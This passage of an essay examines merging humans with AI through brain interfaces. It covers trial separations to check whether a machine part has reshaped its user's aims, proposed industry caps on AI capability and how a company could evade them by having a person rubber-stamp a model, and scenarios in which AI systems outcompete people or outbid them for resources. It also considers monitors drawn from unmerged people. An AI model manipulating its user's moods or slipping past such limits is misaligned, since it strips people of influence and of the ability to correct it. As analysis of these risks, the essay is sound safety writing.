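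People might also lose the wish to leave. A machine part that shaped its user's moods could make separation seem frightening or never worth thinking about. As a precaution, people could schedule trial separations, perhaps a week every year, whether or not they wanted them. They would stay in practice at living without the machine part, and could review the year's decisions without its help. A person whose machine part had only given advice might notice that some of it now looked strange, but any changes written into the brain would still be there during the week off.

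The ability to separate from the machine is helpful but not necessary, since a person whose merger went well would never need it. The option is valuable because nobody can yet verify a machine part's aims. People who merge irreversibly give up this option when they know least about the result.

### Limits on unmerged rivals

Even with all these protections, merged people could lose influence if machines with no human part outcompeted them. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil supports connecting brains directly to computers but has said it would keep people level with AI for only a couple more decades. Bostrom's evolutionary argument likewise implies that unrestrained competitors would crowd out merged people who keep inefficient human habits.

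On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. However, Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

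Such limits would give brain interfaces more time to catch up, and they could reduce the speed lost by keeping a person involved. By Amdahl's law, if a person does 10% of a job and machines work only ten times as fast as people, a rival that uses only machines is about 1.9 times faster. Many people might accept that handicap. But perplexity doesn't measure speed. A model within the limit could still run much faster than a person, or in a million copies.

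The proposals, as reported, concern AI models, and it isn't clear how they would apply to a merged person. If the limit covered the machine part, nobody could merge with anything far beyond human ability, though there would also be less need to. If merged agents were exempt, a company could avoid the limit by attaching a person to its best model and letting that person approve whatever the model did. A limit also wouldn't give the human part any say inside the merged mind.

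Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. The more wealth a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt limits, the richest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AI, though they found that governments had successfully regulated many technologies through international agreements.

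The human part can take a real share in decisions where speed matters only if there are limits on rivals. Such limits matter less to someone who sets only broad aims and leaves the rest to an aligned machine part, because it could work nearly as fast as an unmerged machine.

### People who do not merge

Some people won't merge, because they object to it, can't afford it or aren't medically suitable. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that if emulated brains became the first cheap human-level AI, all humans would have to retire. Retirement could be pleasant for people with savings but disastrous for those without.

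Sotala and Yampolskiy recall that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had replaced many of them. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. People, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so their fate depends much more on whether those rights continue to have any effect.

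Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little power in the states around them. They also describe a severe outcome in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable, though entertainment might be almost free.

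Torres argues that most people would have no choice about merging because the billionaires who run the technology industry would never let the masses join them. This seems too certain, since companies usually want as many customers as they can get, and Merge Labs hopes to make a product that many people will use. But even if the first implant were cheap, the computing power needed to keep up might not be, and people who could afford only a little of it might fall behind almost as quickly as people who had never merged.

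If merging succeeded for only a minority, that minority could become the main danger to everyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group controls something that AI depends on. Even if the AI isn't aligned at all, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of people. The rest of the population needs a highly aligned AI much earlier, and what happens to them depends on how the group treats them. Merged people could be such a group. Many would have a good reason to be kind because their parents and friends hadn't merged, but those ties would be a weak basis for a guarantee, particularly after a few generations.

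Merged people might have a selfish reason to keep the unmerged involved. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, and only unmerged people have judgement that no implant could have altered. They couldn't check a superintelligent machine part's plans, but a man's sister might notice that he had stopped caring about things he used to love. If he had given her the right, before he merged, to call for a trial separation from the machine, she could use it even after he no longer saw a need for one.
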